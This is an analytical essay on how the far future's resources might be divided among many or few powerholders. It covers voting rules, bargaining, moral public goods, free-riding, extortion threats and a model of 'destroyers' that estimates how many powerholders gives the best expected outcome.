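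Quadratic voting responds to intensity more precisely. A voter pays *κv*² for *v* votes, where *κ* sets the price. If she values winning at *x* and thinks each vote raises her chance of winning by *q*, her expected gain is *qvx* − *κv*², which is greatest when *v* = *qx*/(2*κ*). Someone with twice as much at stake buys twice as many votes, so the side with the larger total stake wins. If people with good values care *m* times as much as everyone else, they need a share of only 1/(1 + *m*) to win, or 4.8% if *m* is 20. But linear rivals may care just as much, in which case the threshold is still one half. Casella and Macé also note that when people pay with money, the rich have more influence than others who care equally.

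### Constitutions and divisible property

A constitution could remove the need to win votes by guaranteeing each group a share of distant space and forbidding the others to restrict what it does there. The value curve would then be a straight line, though trade between groups could make it concave. Galaxies are easier to divide than a country's defence or currency, so there is less need for a single decision about all of them. Some decisions would still apply to everyone, such as whether to settle space at all and which kinds of minds anyone may create.

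When linear rivals hold little power, the constitution needn't be very reliable for a share of power to be worth more than an equal chance of total control. Suppose that with probability *t* the constitution holds and people trade as in Forethought's auction, and that otherwise a hostile majority takes everything. If linear rivals hold 1% of power, a 10% share for people with good values is worth 0.91 × *t*, which beats a 10% chance of total control when *t* is above 11%. A 1% share is worth 0.5 × *t*, which beats a 1% chance of total control when *t* is above 2%. If everyone else is a linear rival, however, a share *s* is worth only *t* × *s*. Any chance that the constitution will fail then makes the gamble better, though only slightly if that chance is small.

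A majority that expects to win every vote has much less reason to accept such limits on majority rule than one that expects to lose some. In a laboratory experiment that Casella and Macé describe, 90% of groups preferred quadratic voting to majority rule after using both. But the theory behind the experiment assumes that each voter's preferences are drawn at random, so nobody belongs to a permanent majority.

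### Nash bargaining and the cost of failed talks

Instead of voting, the groups could negotiate, but the terms would depend on what would happen if the talks failed. Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, measures those gains from each side's fallback, meaning the value it expects without an agreement. If two groups with linear preferences are dividing resources, and their fallbacks are *d*₁ and *d*₂ as fractions of the total, the first group gets

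*x* = *d*₁ + ½(1 − *d*₁ − *d*₂).

Each side receives its fallback plus half of what the agreement saves. The table applies this to a 10% minority, treating each group as a single negotiator.

| What happens if talks fail | Minority's fallback | Majority's fallback | Minority's share of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority decides everything | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Each side keeps its proportional share | 10% | 90% | 10% |
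| A war destroys 40% of resources, and the minority has a 10% chance of winning the rest | 6% | 54% | 26% |
| Nobody may use anything | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Nash bargaining doesn't give the value curve a particular shape, because a minority with the same size and preferences can get anything from nothing to half, depending on what happens if talks fail. If a majority vote follows, the curve is a step again. If each side can veto any use of resources, even a tiny minority can demand half, so the curve rises steeply at the start and then flattens. But a veto would help people with bad values just as much.

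If an easygoing majority controlled everything, people with good values might still get nothing. The majority would lose nothing by giving them the distant galaxies, but they would have nothing to offer in return. Since the majority can't gain, the product of the two sides' gains is zero under any agreement, and Nash's rule doesn't determine whether the galaxies are given away or left empty. The large gains in the Milky Way bargain depend on the minority already having a claim to something the majority wants.

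With more than two groups, smaller coalitions can also break away from a general agreement. If three equal groups decide by majority rule, any two can divide everything and exclude the third. If each pair is equally likely to form, a group has a two-thirds chance of getting half, so its expected share is one third, equal to its proportion. Tomasik notes that different ways of extending Nash's rule to many parties can give different results.

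The best time to make a deal changes as fallbacks change. Tomasik thinks that the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small but could grow considerably, so he wouldn't accept a poor settlement now. He also recognises that waiting is risky. Groupon, for example, turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012. Timing matters especially under majority rule, because a group that grows from 45% to 55% of voters can get everything without a deal, where before it would have got nothing. While it is still the minority, it has a strong reason to delay, and the current majority has an equally strong reason to offer constitutional protection before losing its position.

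## The case that shared goods need many powerholders

People with good values gain little from trade when every other powerholder has a private project that could use any number of galaxies. But people with such projects may also share a weaker wish, such as for a universe with many happy civilisations. They could then all gain by agreeing to give up their private projects and pursue the shared wish instead, and each would gain more if more people took part. A single ruler with the same wishes would have nobody to make this deal with.

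They would be paying for a moral public good, something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Such goods are hard to fund because nobody can charge for them. Harbour fees may once have paid for lighthouses, since only ships that used the harbour got the full benefit of the light. But anyone who is glad that a distant galaxy is full of happy people benefits whether or not she has paid.

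### From poverty relief to distant galaxies

The idea began with an argument about poverty in *Capitalism and Freedom*, by the economist Milton Friedman (1962). Friedman wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him, so he benefited equally from its relief whoever paid for it. People might therefore all be willing to help the poor "provided everyone else did", but unwilling to give as much without that assurance. Friedman thought that public pressure could provide the assurance in a small community, but much less easily in a large and impersonal one, so he accepted government action to set a minimum standard of living.

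*Pareto Optimal Redistribution* (Hochman and Rodgers, 1969) models the same idea. Mutt earns $10,000 a year, Jeff earns $3,000, and Mutt is better off when Jeff's income rises. A transfer from Mutt to Jeff can then benefit both, which makes a case for redistribution that doesn't depend on fairness. If Mutt were the only rich person, he would probably give Jeff the money himself. Among many rich people, each may leave the giving to the others, and Hochman and Rodgers suggested that this temptation could be the reason for having a government. The theory had a mixed reception even among their colleagues. According to *The Hardest of All the Problems* (Kuehn, 2022), James Buchanan at first made an even broader argument for redistribution but had largely rejected it by the mid-1970s.

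This requires very little concern for others. Waldmann (2007), in *The Simple Analytics of Progressive Income Redistribution*, notes that redistribution can benefit everyone even if people give a stranger's wellbeing only 0.00001 times the weight of their own.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano named these goods in *Moral public goods* (2020). In his example, a kingdom has a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares about as much about himself as about all the peasants combined. Welfare is logarithmic in income, so a coin adds 10,000 times as much to a peasant's welfare as to a noble's. But a noble cares only a millionth as much about any one peasant as about himself, so he values a coin given away at a hundredth of a coin kept. If all thousand nobles give a coin, each noble loses one coin and the peasants gain a thousand, which he values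 at ten times his loss.

If the tax revenue goes to the peasants and the tax doesn't reduce anyone's earnings, each noble's ideal tax rate is 45%, and he prefers any rate below 90% to no tax at all. *Moral public goods* similarly concludes that the argument supports redistributing roughly 50% of income, but not 99%.

In a large group, nobles with a wide range of attitudes would support a tax but give nothing themselves. One reader wondered whether such people exist, objecting that this requires a very particular level of charity. A noble who cared ten times less about the peasants would be indifferent to the first coin of tax, and one who cared a hundred times more would be indifferent to giving that coin alone. Any level of concern within this thousandfold range creates a moral public good. With ten billion equal donors, the range would be ten-billionfold.

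### How many people a shared good needs

Forethought applies the same reasoning to the resources of the far future. Suppose that *N* people have equal resources, and that each values a dollar spent on her own project at 1 and a dollar spent by anyone on the shared good at *m*, which is less than 1. Her utility is

*u* = *x* + *m* × *y*,

where *x* is the spending on her own project and *y* is everyone's spending on the shared good. She gets nothing from other people's private projects. If she moves a dollar to the shared good by herself, she loses 1 and gains *m*, so she won't do it. If all *N* people move a dollar, each loses 1 and gains *m* × *N*. Joint funding therefore pays only if *N* is at least 1/*m*, and at exactly 1/*m* they break even.

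In Forethought's simplest case, a million people each own a galaxy and would like to fill it with simulations of themselves. Each values a galaxy of some shared good a thousandth as much. If they all switch to the shared good, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies worth a thousandth as much to her, a thousandfold gain. Hybrid goods could hardly ever offer so large a gain to people with linear preferences. With only 999 people, switching would bring no gain, and a single ruler would fill every galaxy with simulations of himself.

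In *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought guesses that *m* lies between one in a million and one, with each factor of ten equally likely. The chance that a group of *N* people is large enough is then log₁₀(*N*)/6, which is 17% for ten people, 50% for a thousand and 100% for a million. Forethought doubts that *m* could be much smaller than one in a million, because people might not be able to tell such a weak preference from none. People with such a weak preference could probably also make a better deal with a smaller group who shared more of their values.

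Counting powerholders is misleading if power is very unequal. Consider a deal in which everyone commits all their resources to the shared good. Someone who holds a fraction *w* of all resources, and values resources spent on the shared good at a fraction *m* of those spent on her own project, gives up *w* and gets *m*, so she gains only if *w* is less than *m*. If she held half of all resources and *m* were a thousandth, she would refuse. A million others could still make the deal among themselves, but only with the other half of the resources.

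Forethought's main example has $100 trillion of wealth and up to 10 billion people. It extends the earlier example, in which each person spent her first $400 on basics, by adding a third term for the shared good:

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*.

As before, *x* is her spending on basics, *y* is her spending on private projects, and *g* is everyone's spending on the shared good. The table includes results for two smaller populations, calculated with the same formula.

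| Who controls the $100 trillion | Basics | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 4 billion people acting together | $1.6 trillion | $98.4 trillion | $0 |
| 6 billion people acting together | $1.7 trillion | $0 | $98.3 trillion |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

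The ruler stops buying basics at $400, as in the earlier example. Ten billion people with $10,000 each, acting separately, also stop at $400, which leaves each of them $9,600 for private projects. If they act together, each dollar a person gives brings $10 billion to the shared good, which she values at 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05. That is twice the value of a dollar spent on private projects, so she gives those up. Once she has spent $100 on basics, another dollar of them is also worth less to her than 0.05, so she spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on the shared good.

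The switch happens at five billion people, where the value of giving a dollar together reaches 0.025. Funding for the shared good then jumps from nothing to $98 trillion. But the deal there leaves everyone only as well off as before, so even a small negotiating cost could prevent it. With ten billion people, each person's utility nearly doubles, from 260 to 505. The five-billion threshold works better as an illustration than as an estimate of how many people we would need, because it implies an *m* far below the range in Forethought's later guess.

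Suppose the shared good is what the correct moral view recommends. Nobody in the example counts as having good values, because nobody would put most of her resources behind it by herself. The share *s* is therefore zero in every row, yet the shared good gets either nothing or almost everything, depending on how many people care about it a little and whether they can act together. In a group of ten million people with linear preferences, those who value the shared good a thousandth as much as their private projects and those who value it a millionth as much would all gain if everyone gave it everything.

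### Free-riding and three remedies

Each person would gain even more by letting the others pay. If ten billion people fund the shared good and one of them secretly keeps her money, her utility is 755 instead of 505, because she has her private projects and the shared good is smaller by only one part in ten billion. If everyone keeps their money, each gets only 260.

Economists study this temptation with public goods games. Players receive some money and choose how much to put into a common pool, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among them. The amount each player gets back per unit contributed corresponds to *m*. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* gives the same condition for these games. If *N* is greater than 1/*m*, the group does best when everyone contributes everything, but each player still does best by contributing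 nothing.

In *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*, Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues (2019) ran games with groups of 100 and 1,000 people, who made one decision a day for two weeks. At both sizes, full cooperation would have multiplied everyone's money by ten. Players contributed about 47% of their money on the first day, and contributions began to fall after a few days. Average contributions were indistinguishable between the two group sizes.

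Other evidence on group size is mixed. According to *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II*, larger groups cooperate more if the total benefit grows with the number of people, as it would for the shared good here, and less if the total is fixed. But *Smaller Saami Herding Groups Cooperate More in a Public Goods Experiment* found less cooperation in larger groups, and it cites a meta-analysis covering 18 countries in which group size had no significant effect. None of these studies shows that millions of people would voluntarily fund a shared good.

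Players in these games also get some of their money back, whereas people who fund a moral public good may get only the knowledge that it exists. An experiment by Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, is closer to that situation. Groups took turns drawing on a resource, and each could use it up or leave some for the next group, which could not repay them. When people decided individually how much to take, they almost always destroyed the resource, mainly because a minority took far more than was sustainable. When they voted on how much to take, they consistently preserved it. *Cooperating with the future* explains that voting let a cooperative majority restrain the rest and reassured people who would cooperate only if others did. Voting preserved the resource only when the result was binding on everyone.

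These results support taxation, which is also the remedy Forethought favours. A tax gives people the assurance Friedman described, because nobody can refuse to pay. But it also takes money from people who don't value the good, and a good that only a minority wants may get no funding. Voters may also try to make others bear the cost. *Collective choice fosters sustainable resource management in the presence of asymmetric opportunities* notes that people sharing a resource would gain most by voting to take the maximum themselves and exclude the others, although it predicts that equal shares would win a majority more easily.

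A tax must also apply to the people who share the good. Forethought therefore wants power to be widely distributed, but not among millions of independent states or among owners who answer to no government. Christiano gives an example in which people in rich countries care equally about themselves, their country and the world. Each country acting alone might send 10% of its redistribution abroad, even though everyone would prefer a joint commitment to send 50%. But a government that can tax every galaxy is also an attractive target for anyone who wants to rule alone, so creating one could make a bottleneck more likely.

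Social norms are less promising. Forethought thinks social pressure works best in communities of up to a few hundred or a few thousand people, and that it may serve arbitrary goals as easily as good ones. Enforcement can also leave a group worse off. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tested 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants, in groups of two to twenty. In the first wave, letting players pay to fine one another raised average contributions from 73% to 80%. But the fines cost both sides money, and a measure of the group's overall earnings fell by 11%. The effect ranged from a gain of 43% to a loss of 44%, depending on the rules. In a second wave, the average loss was about half as large, and chance could more easily explain it.

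The third remedy is an assurance contract, a voluntary agreement in which people promise to contribute only if enough others do. One irrational or misjudged person can block a contract that everyone must sign, but if only 90% must sign, each person has a reason to hold out in the hope that enough others will sign. Forethought models a thousand people who value the shared good at 1% of their private projects and decide simultaneously whether to sign. In equilibrium, each signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time, even though success would be worth nine times her contribution to each signatory.

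Larger gains make the contract more likely to succeed, but they have to be very large. With 100 million people and an *m* of one in a thousand, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. With an *m* of one in 100,000, it almost always fails, even though each person would get $900 of value for $1. Forethought puts the chance of success in this case at 0.001%, but solving its equation gives about 0.1%. For large groups, the same equation implies that a 50% chance of success requires about 0.17/*m*² people. If *m* is one in a thousand, a thousand people are enough to make a deal worthwhile, but the contract needs about 170,000 to have a 50% chance of success. If *m* is one in a million, it needs about 170 billion.

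Superintelligence might make people's preferences predictable enough for unanimous contracts to work. But someone who expected such a contract could change her preferences so that she no longer cared about the shared good. The organiser would then leave her out, and the others would pay for the good. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to pay. The organiser could commit to including everyone who had ever cared about the good, but people could try to change their preferences before he committed. Forethought hasn't found a voluntary mechanism that avoids these problems, though it has spent less time on mechanisms with several rounds, in which people can see who has already contributed.

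A proposal called evidential cooperation in large worlds could also lead even a dictator to fund shared goods. It assumes that reality contains huge numbers of agents beyond our reach who make decisions in similar ways to us. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the world, including news about what these agents do. If the dictator funds the shared good, that is evidence that they do too, and he values what all of them create, whereas making copies of himself is evidence that they copy themselves, and their copies are mostly worthless to him. The gain from cooperating therefore depends on how many agents with correlated choices share his moral goal for each one that shares his private goal, and Forethought suggests the ratio could exceed 10³⁰. He can't free-ride, because keeping his money would be evidence that the others keep theirs. But he has no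 reason to take part if he counts only what his choice causes. Even someone who accepts evidential decision theory may doubt that the correlation is strong enough, and Forethought's authors disagree about how large the gain would be.

### When a single ruler would do as well

For causal deals, the case for many powerholders depends on private spending not having diminishing returns. Suppose private spending does have diminishing returns, and each person's utility is √*x* + 0.05*g*, where *x* is their private spending and *g* is total spending on the shared good. With $10,000 in total, a single ruler would spend $100 privately and $9,900 on the shared good. A hundred people with $100 each would spend all of it privately if they acted separately. If they coordinated, each would keep one cent, leaving $9,999 for the shared good. Dividing power therefore cuts the fraction spent on the shared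 good from 99% to zero without coordination, and raises it only to 99.99% with coordination. Forethought finds the same ranking for a wider family of utility functions with diminishing returns.

If people want nothing more for themselves past some point, a single ruler can give more to a shared good than a coordinated group would. In another of Forethought's examples, the first unit of private spending is worth 1 to a person, further units are worth nothing to her, and each unit of the shared good is worth *k*. With 1,000 units in total and *k* = 0.005, a ruler keeps one unit and gives 999. A hundred people acting together each keep one unit and give 900 in total, because if they all gave up their last unit, each would gain only 100 × 0.005 = 0.5. With more than 200 people, they would give everything. The ruler's advantage would be tiny on a cosmic scale, since a million people who each kept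 one galaxy would use only 0.005% of the 20 billion within reach.

People may also spend a fixed fraction of their resources on moral goods, whatever those goods cost. If the fraction is 10%, a sole ruler gives 10% of all resources, and ten billion people give the same total whether or not they coordinate. Forethought shows that a person could behave this way if a selfish part and an altruistic part of her mind bargained over her spending. But the altruistic part would have to care about what she gives rather than how much of the good exists, and Forethought admits that this makes the good more like a private one. If she cared about the total instead, people would free-ride again. Ten people who would each give 10% as sole ruler would give only 1.1% of their combined resources if they acted separately, and 10% if they acted together. Even with coordination, having many powerholders wouldn't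 raise funding above what a sole ruler would provide.

As evidence for fixed fractions, Forethought says that people rarely give much more of their income after learning that some charities are far more effective than they thought. It cites no study for this. Donors might not believe the claims about effectiveness, or they might give in order to feel or appear generous. One reader of Christiano's post argued for the second explanation, saying that people who really wanted to end extreme poverty would try harder to coordinate foreign aid between countries. The reader later acknowledged overlooking the World Bank and the international target of giving 0.7% of national income.

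Christiano thinks people donate for much the same reason that they chip in for a local park, even though a single donation makes little difference. If so, the size of their donations doesn't show how much they would give as part of a binding agreement. It would be more informative to see how their votes on taxes for a cause changed when they learned what the money could achieve.

### What people would agree to fund

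People may prefer to coordinate with a smaller group whose values are closer to their own. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values a good for her nation 0.01 times as much as her private project, and a good for everyone 0.0001 times as much. If everyone has equal resources and her nation has a billion of the world's ten billion people, national funding is worth 1 billion × 0.01 = 10 million to her, while universal funding is worth only 10 billion × 0.0001 = 1 million. She would prefer to fund the universal good only if she valued it more than a tenth as much as the national one, because her nation has a tenth of the world's people.

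It follows that adding people to every nation in proportion can't make anyone switch from a universal good to a national one. Forethought gives an example of such a switch, but the numbers don't support it. Ten people, one from each of ten nations, value national glory 80% as much as copies of themselves and hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) 11% as much. They coordinate on hedonium, which is worth 10 × 0.11 = 1.1 to each of them. Forethought expects them to switch to national glory if there are two people from each nation. But national glory would then be worth 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 to each person and hedonium 20 × 0.11 = 2.2, so they should stay with hedonium. They would have reason to switch if the new people came mostly from one nation.

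The good that people agree on could also be worthless or harmful. Forethought mentions leaving large regions of space as nature preserves, which it considers worth nothing, and punishing wrongdoers excessively, which it considers harmful. If private projects were worth 1% of the best use of resources, and everyone coordinated on nature preserves instead, the value of the future would fall from 0.01 to 0. More powerholders would then make the outcome worse by making the deal possible. Forethought doubts that such cases would dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed, but people can easily agree on something worthless without opposing anyone's values.

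If moral realism is true, there is more reason for optimism, because many people might give the correct view at least a little weight, and coordination could then direct most spending toward it. But humans might agree to fill the universe with human-like minds when other minds could flourish far more with the same resources. The argument fails if people share no moral goals, or if their values fully converge, because they would then fund the same thing without a deal. Between these extremes, coordination could greatly increase funding for the goals people share, though it might make it easier to threaten everyone at once.

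## Whether threats and destroyers undo the gains from trade

The auction for distant galaxies and the deals over shared goods both leave out deliberate harm. At worst, powerholders outbid people with good values for galaxies or leave others to fund the shared goods. If some powerholders would do deliberate harm, a larger group of powerholders brings more danger as well as more chances to trade, and a smaller group could be better.

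### Threats and trades

Forethought illustrates the danger with two people, Alice and Bob. Bob cares a lot about whether people mistreat animals, and Alice doesn't. If Alice already keeps animals badly because it is cheap, Bob can pay her to treat them better, and both gain. But Alice could instead commit to mistreating a large number of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. She would have no reason to do this if Bob didn't care about the animals.

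Suppose Bob has ten galaxies, each worth 1 to him, and Alice threatens to harm him unless he gives her four. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, he loses 8 from the harm and ends up with a total value of 2. If he yields, he ends up with 6, so yielding is better. But he would have had 10 if Alice had never existed, and she will use the four galaxies for something he doesn't value. A trade can't leave him below 10, because he can turn it down and keep what he has.

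Laws against extortion would help, but they may be hard to write. Most legal systems already punish threats of violence and let people out of contracts they signed under duress. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, points out that these laws don't forbid every demand backed by an unwelcome consequence. Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money because he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness would distress her. No existing legal system rules out all threats that destroy value, which suggests that an objective line between extortion and lawful demands may be hard to find. People who expect to gain from threats also have a reason to oppose such laws.

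Bob could adopt a policy of never yielding to threats. If Alice believed him, she would have nothing to gain from threatening him. If she didn't believe him, or had already committed to carrying out her threat, the threatened harm would happen.

There is little evidence on how common such threats would be. Forethought says that it hasn't looked into the subject in depth and that few people publish on it, partly because discussing threats may encourage them. The figures below are therefore illustrative.

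### What carrying out threats would cost

Let *e* be the fraction of all resources that people use to carry out threats, and let *w* be how many times as heavily a unit of bads weighs as a unit of goods. If everything else goes to the best possible use, the value of the future is

(1 − *e*) − *we*.

In MacAskill's example, *e* is 1%. If bads and goods weigh equally, the future loses 2 percentage points of its value. If bads weigh a hundred times as much as goods, the future's value is −0.01, slightly worse than extinction. In unpublished work on moral uncertainty, MacAskill estimates that bads should get about four to ten times the weight of goods, which would make the loss 5 to 11 percentage points.

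Whether this undoes the gains from trade depends on how large those gains were. In the auction model, the future was worth 0.50 when people with good values and linear rivals each held 1% of power. If threats use up 1% of resources, it is worth 0.495 − 0.01*w*, which is 0.395 when *w* is 10. A 1% chance of total control is worth 0.01, assuming that a sole ruler has nobody to threaten or fear. Holding 1% of power for certain is therefore still better, unless bads weigh more than about 49 times as much as goods.

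However, when linear rivals hold half of everyone else's power, a 1% share is worth only 0.0198 even without threats. The same threats reduce it to 0.0096, even if bads and goods count equally, so the gamble on total control becomes slightly better.

Threats can also do harm when nobody carries them out. Forethought suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to those who will. In the auction example, they would have to lose 98% of their galaxies before a 1% chance of total control was as good. If everyone else is a linear rival, people with the correct view gain nothing from trade, and any loss to extortion makes the gamble the better option.

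### Why some moral views are more sensitive to harm

On an unbounded linear view, goods and bads add up, as in the formula above. If value has an upper bound, the result also depends on when you apply diminishing returns. Under joint aggregation, you subtract all the bads from all the goods and then apply diminishing returns to the difference. Under separate aggregation, you apply diminishing returns to the goods and to the bads separately, then add the results.

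One example is the function v(*x*) = *x*/(1 + |*x*|), which rises towards 1 as goods accumulate and falls towards −1 as bads do. Suppose one unit of goods is a flourishing civilisation around a single star, and one unit of bads is something on the same scale that is as bad as the civilisation is good. The civilisation alone is then worth 0.5, which fits the intuition that such a future would already be very good.

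| Goods | Bads | Value under joint aggregation | Value under separate aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 10²² | 1 | almost 1 | 0.50 |
| 10²² | 1,000 | almost 1 | 0.001 |

There are about 10²² stars within humanity's reach. Under separate aggregation, a civilisation that filled them all with goods would lose half its value if just one star's resources were used to produce bads instead. That is the same proportion as about four millionths of a cent out of the world's present wealth, which MacAskill puts at $400 trillion.

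Joint aggregation avoids this result but has a strange implication. It assigns a value of zero, the same as extinction, to a future with a million galaxies of flourishing and a million galaxies of equally weighty suffering. Adding one good civilisation around one star raises that value to 0.5. MacAskill finds it implausible that such a small change could matter so much, and considers separate aggregation the more natural method.

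Forethought uses these distinctions to judge whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future, one worth at least half as much as a best feasible future. In the column for threats, it assumes that people use a small but meaningful fraction of resources to carry out threats.

| Moral view | With threats | If nobody can make value-destroying threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded above, joint aggregation, bads not very heavy | Mostly-great future likely | Likely |
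| Bounded above, joint aggregation, bads very heavy | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded above, separate aggregation, with a lower bound of similar or somewhat greater size | Value of zero at most | Likely |
| Bounded above, separate aggregation, with a far larger lower bound or none | Probably worse than extinction | Likely |
| Unbounded and linear, bads not very heavy | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view is unusually resource-compatible with others | Unlikely |
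| Unbounded and linear, bads very heavy | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The last column looks too optimistic for separate aggregation. If one bad star in 10²² is enough to halve the future's value, people would have to prevent nearly all cruelty and neglect in addition to threats, including harm that nobody intended as leverage. The column may be too pessimistic for linear views. It reflects Forethought's expectation that many powerful people will have linear preferences, but in the auction model a linear view still achieves half of all possible value if rivals are no more common than people with good values.

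### What happens to concavity in a large universe

A bounded view is nearly linear in practice if the bound applies to the whole universe (see the first section). Suppose value is the square root of all the goods that exist, and humanity could add at most a millionth of what exists elsewhere. Without trade, a 1% share of power would then achieve 0.010000002 of the value humanity could add. A 1% chance of total control would achieve 0.01, so the two are almost equally good. If no goods existed elsewhere, the same share would achieve 0.10.

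Distant aliens therefore remove almost all the concavity that comes from the moral view, but not the concavity that comes from trade, because they don't change what an easygoer would accept in exchange for a galaxy.

The sensitivity to bads can also remain. Suppose a million units of goods exist elsewhere, and a person values goods at the square root of their total but counts bads in full. One more unit of goods is worth only 0.0005, so a unit of bads outweighs 2,000 units of goods. Carrying out threats with just 0.05% of humanity's resources would cancel the value of everything else humanity did. On such a view, a large universe removes the reason to prefer a sure small share but makes threats more serious.

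Applying the bound only to the difference humanity makes would preserve the concavity. MacAskill objects that such a view can rank one option above a second even if the second gives the universe at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some levels.

Someone who is unsure which moral view is correct also has to decide how to compare them. MacAskill imagines a person who gives equal credence to three views. All three value the best feasible future at 1 and extinction at 0, but two value the worst feasible future at −1 and the third at −10,000. The worst future's average value is about −3,300, so even a 0.03% chance of it would cancel out the best future. This result depends on the arbitrary assumption that the views agree on the difference in value between extinction and the best future. If they instead agree on the difference between the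 worst and best futures, the worst is only about twice as bad as the best is good. Philosophers haven't settled which scale to use, and the choice heavily affects how seriously an uncertain person should take threats.

### Whether more powerholders bring more harm

Moorhouse warned OscarD, in the thread below MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, that a reasonable view with diminishing returns to goods will count bads more heavily than goods or let the weight of bads diminish more slowly. He added that if there are particular ways to create a lot of disvalue, the expected quantity of bads could grow with the number of actors, much as the quantity of goods does.

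Whether spreading power raises expected harm depends on how much harm malicious people can do with a small share of it. If harm is proportional to their share, expected harm is the same for any number of randomly chosen powerholders. If they can do more than proportional harm with a small share, spreading power raises expected harm for the same mathematical reason that it raises expected good.

Suppose that one person in a hundred has good values and one in a thousand is malicious, and that the good or harm each group does is the square root of its share of power. A single ruler produces an expected 0.01 of good and 0.001 of harm. A very large group produces 0.10 of good and 0.032 of harm. The large group is better if good and harm weigh equally, but the single ruler is better if harm weighs more than about three times as much. OscarD's argument therefore needs an assumption about the weight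 of harm, which he didn't state in his comment. MacAskill's estimate of four to ten times would reverse his conclusion in this example.

### Adding destroyers to the auction

In the extreme case, a person needs hardly any power to ruin everything. Forethought calls such people destroyers and adds them to the model of bodhisattvas, rivals and easygoers. If even one powerholder is a destroyer, the future is worth nothing. Otherwise, its value is the same as in the original model.

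Forethought plots the result without giving a formula, but the earlier formula for bodhisattvas (probability *p*) and rivals (probability *q*) is easy to extend. Let each of the *N* powerholders also have a probability *d* of being a destroyer. The chance of having no destroyers is (1 − *d*)^*N*. This includes groups made up only of easygoers, which have a probability of (1 − *p* − *q* − *d*)^*N* and produce nothing. In the remaining cases, the bodhisattvas' expected fraction of the distant galaxies is still *p*/(*p* + *q*), so

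E = *p*/(*p* + *q*) × [(1 − *d*)^*N* − (1 − *p* − *q* − *d*)^*N*].

Each new powerholder makes an all-easygoer group less likely but a destroyer more likely. When the probabilities are small, the two effects balance at about

*N* = ln(1 + (*p* + *q*)/*d*)/(*p* + *q*).

With one bodhisattva and one rival per 10,000 people and one destroyer per million, this is ln(201)/0.0002, or about 27,000 powerholders. The table shows the expected value of the future at this destroyer rate and at both ends of the range Forethought considers.

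| Powerholders | One destroyer in 10,000 | One destroyer in a million | One destroyer in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | almost 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 10,000,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.45 |
| Best number | 5,500 | 27,000 | 50,000 |

The destroyer rate varies ten-thousandfold across the table, but the best number of powerholders varies only ninefold. A group slightly larger or smaller than the best size does almost as well. At one destroyer per million, any group of 10,000 to 130,000 people achieves at least 88% of the maximum.

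Forethought puts the best number at about 10,000. It assumes the destroyer rate is between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million, with each factor of ten equally likely, and calls this a wild guess. Averaging the formula over that range, with the other rates unchanged, moves the peak from 27,000 to about 18,000, because large groups do so badly if destroyers are common. This matches Forethought's figure to the nearest power of ten.

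Large groups do much worse in the model if a destroyer can make the future worse than extinction. Let −*L* be the value of a future with a destroyer in it. At one destroyer per million people, the best number of powerholders falls to about 21,000 when *L* is 1 and 11,000 when *L* is 10. When *L* is 100, no number of powerholders gives a positive expected value. Even the first person adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a bodhisattva and a one-in-a-million chance of a future 100 times as bad as the best future is good, so the expected gain and loss exactly cancel. Whether *L* is below *p*/*d* therefore matters more than the exact size of the group.

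### Whether one actor could destroy so much

The model assumes that a single person can ruin everything, which Forethought considers somewhat unlikely. Under that assumption, humanity should never share power equally. Even if only one person in 100 million were a destroyer, eight billion powerholders would include about 80 destroyers, and the future would almost certainly be worth nothing.

Forethought's examples are a space race that wastes most resources and false vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which space drops to a lower energy state, destroying everything in the affected region. The person responsible might not want destruction but be reckless enough to risk it. Forethought thinks the most plausible case is a destroyer who acts secretly after powerholders have spread across space. It expects the other powerholders to foresee this and let nobody leave the solar system without a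 verifiable commitment not to attempt such destruction. However, an authority that could enforce this rule would itself have great power and need checks.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the technology lets one person destroy everything and that nobody can stop them. If one person in a million is a destroyer, the expected value of the future is 0.50 with 27,000 powerholders and 0.45 with eight billion. Sharing power with everyone therefore lowers the expected value by about 9%, whereas giving it all to one person lowers it to only 0.0001. So unless bads weigh very heavily, a modest chance that destroyers can succeed is a reason to prefer tens of thousands of powerholders to billions, but not to prefer a dictator.

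Safeguards that stop most destroyers would help large groups more than small ones. If the safeguards independently stopped 99 attempts in 100, the effective rate of destroyers would fall from one in a million to one in 100 million. A million powerholders would then achieve 0.50 instead of 0.18.

Limiting the number of powerholders also helps only if it limits access to the dangerous technology. If any competent engineer could trigger the catastrophe, a dictatorship with a million such engineers would have a million potential destroyers. A future with a destroyer in it also isn't always worth zero, because a catastrophe after billions of years of flourishing wouldn't undo the lives already lived.

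### Races that burn the prize

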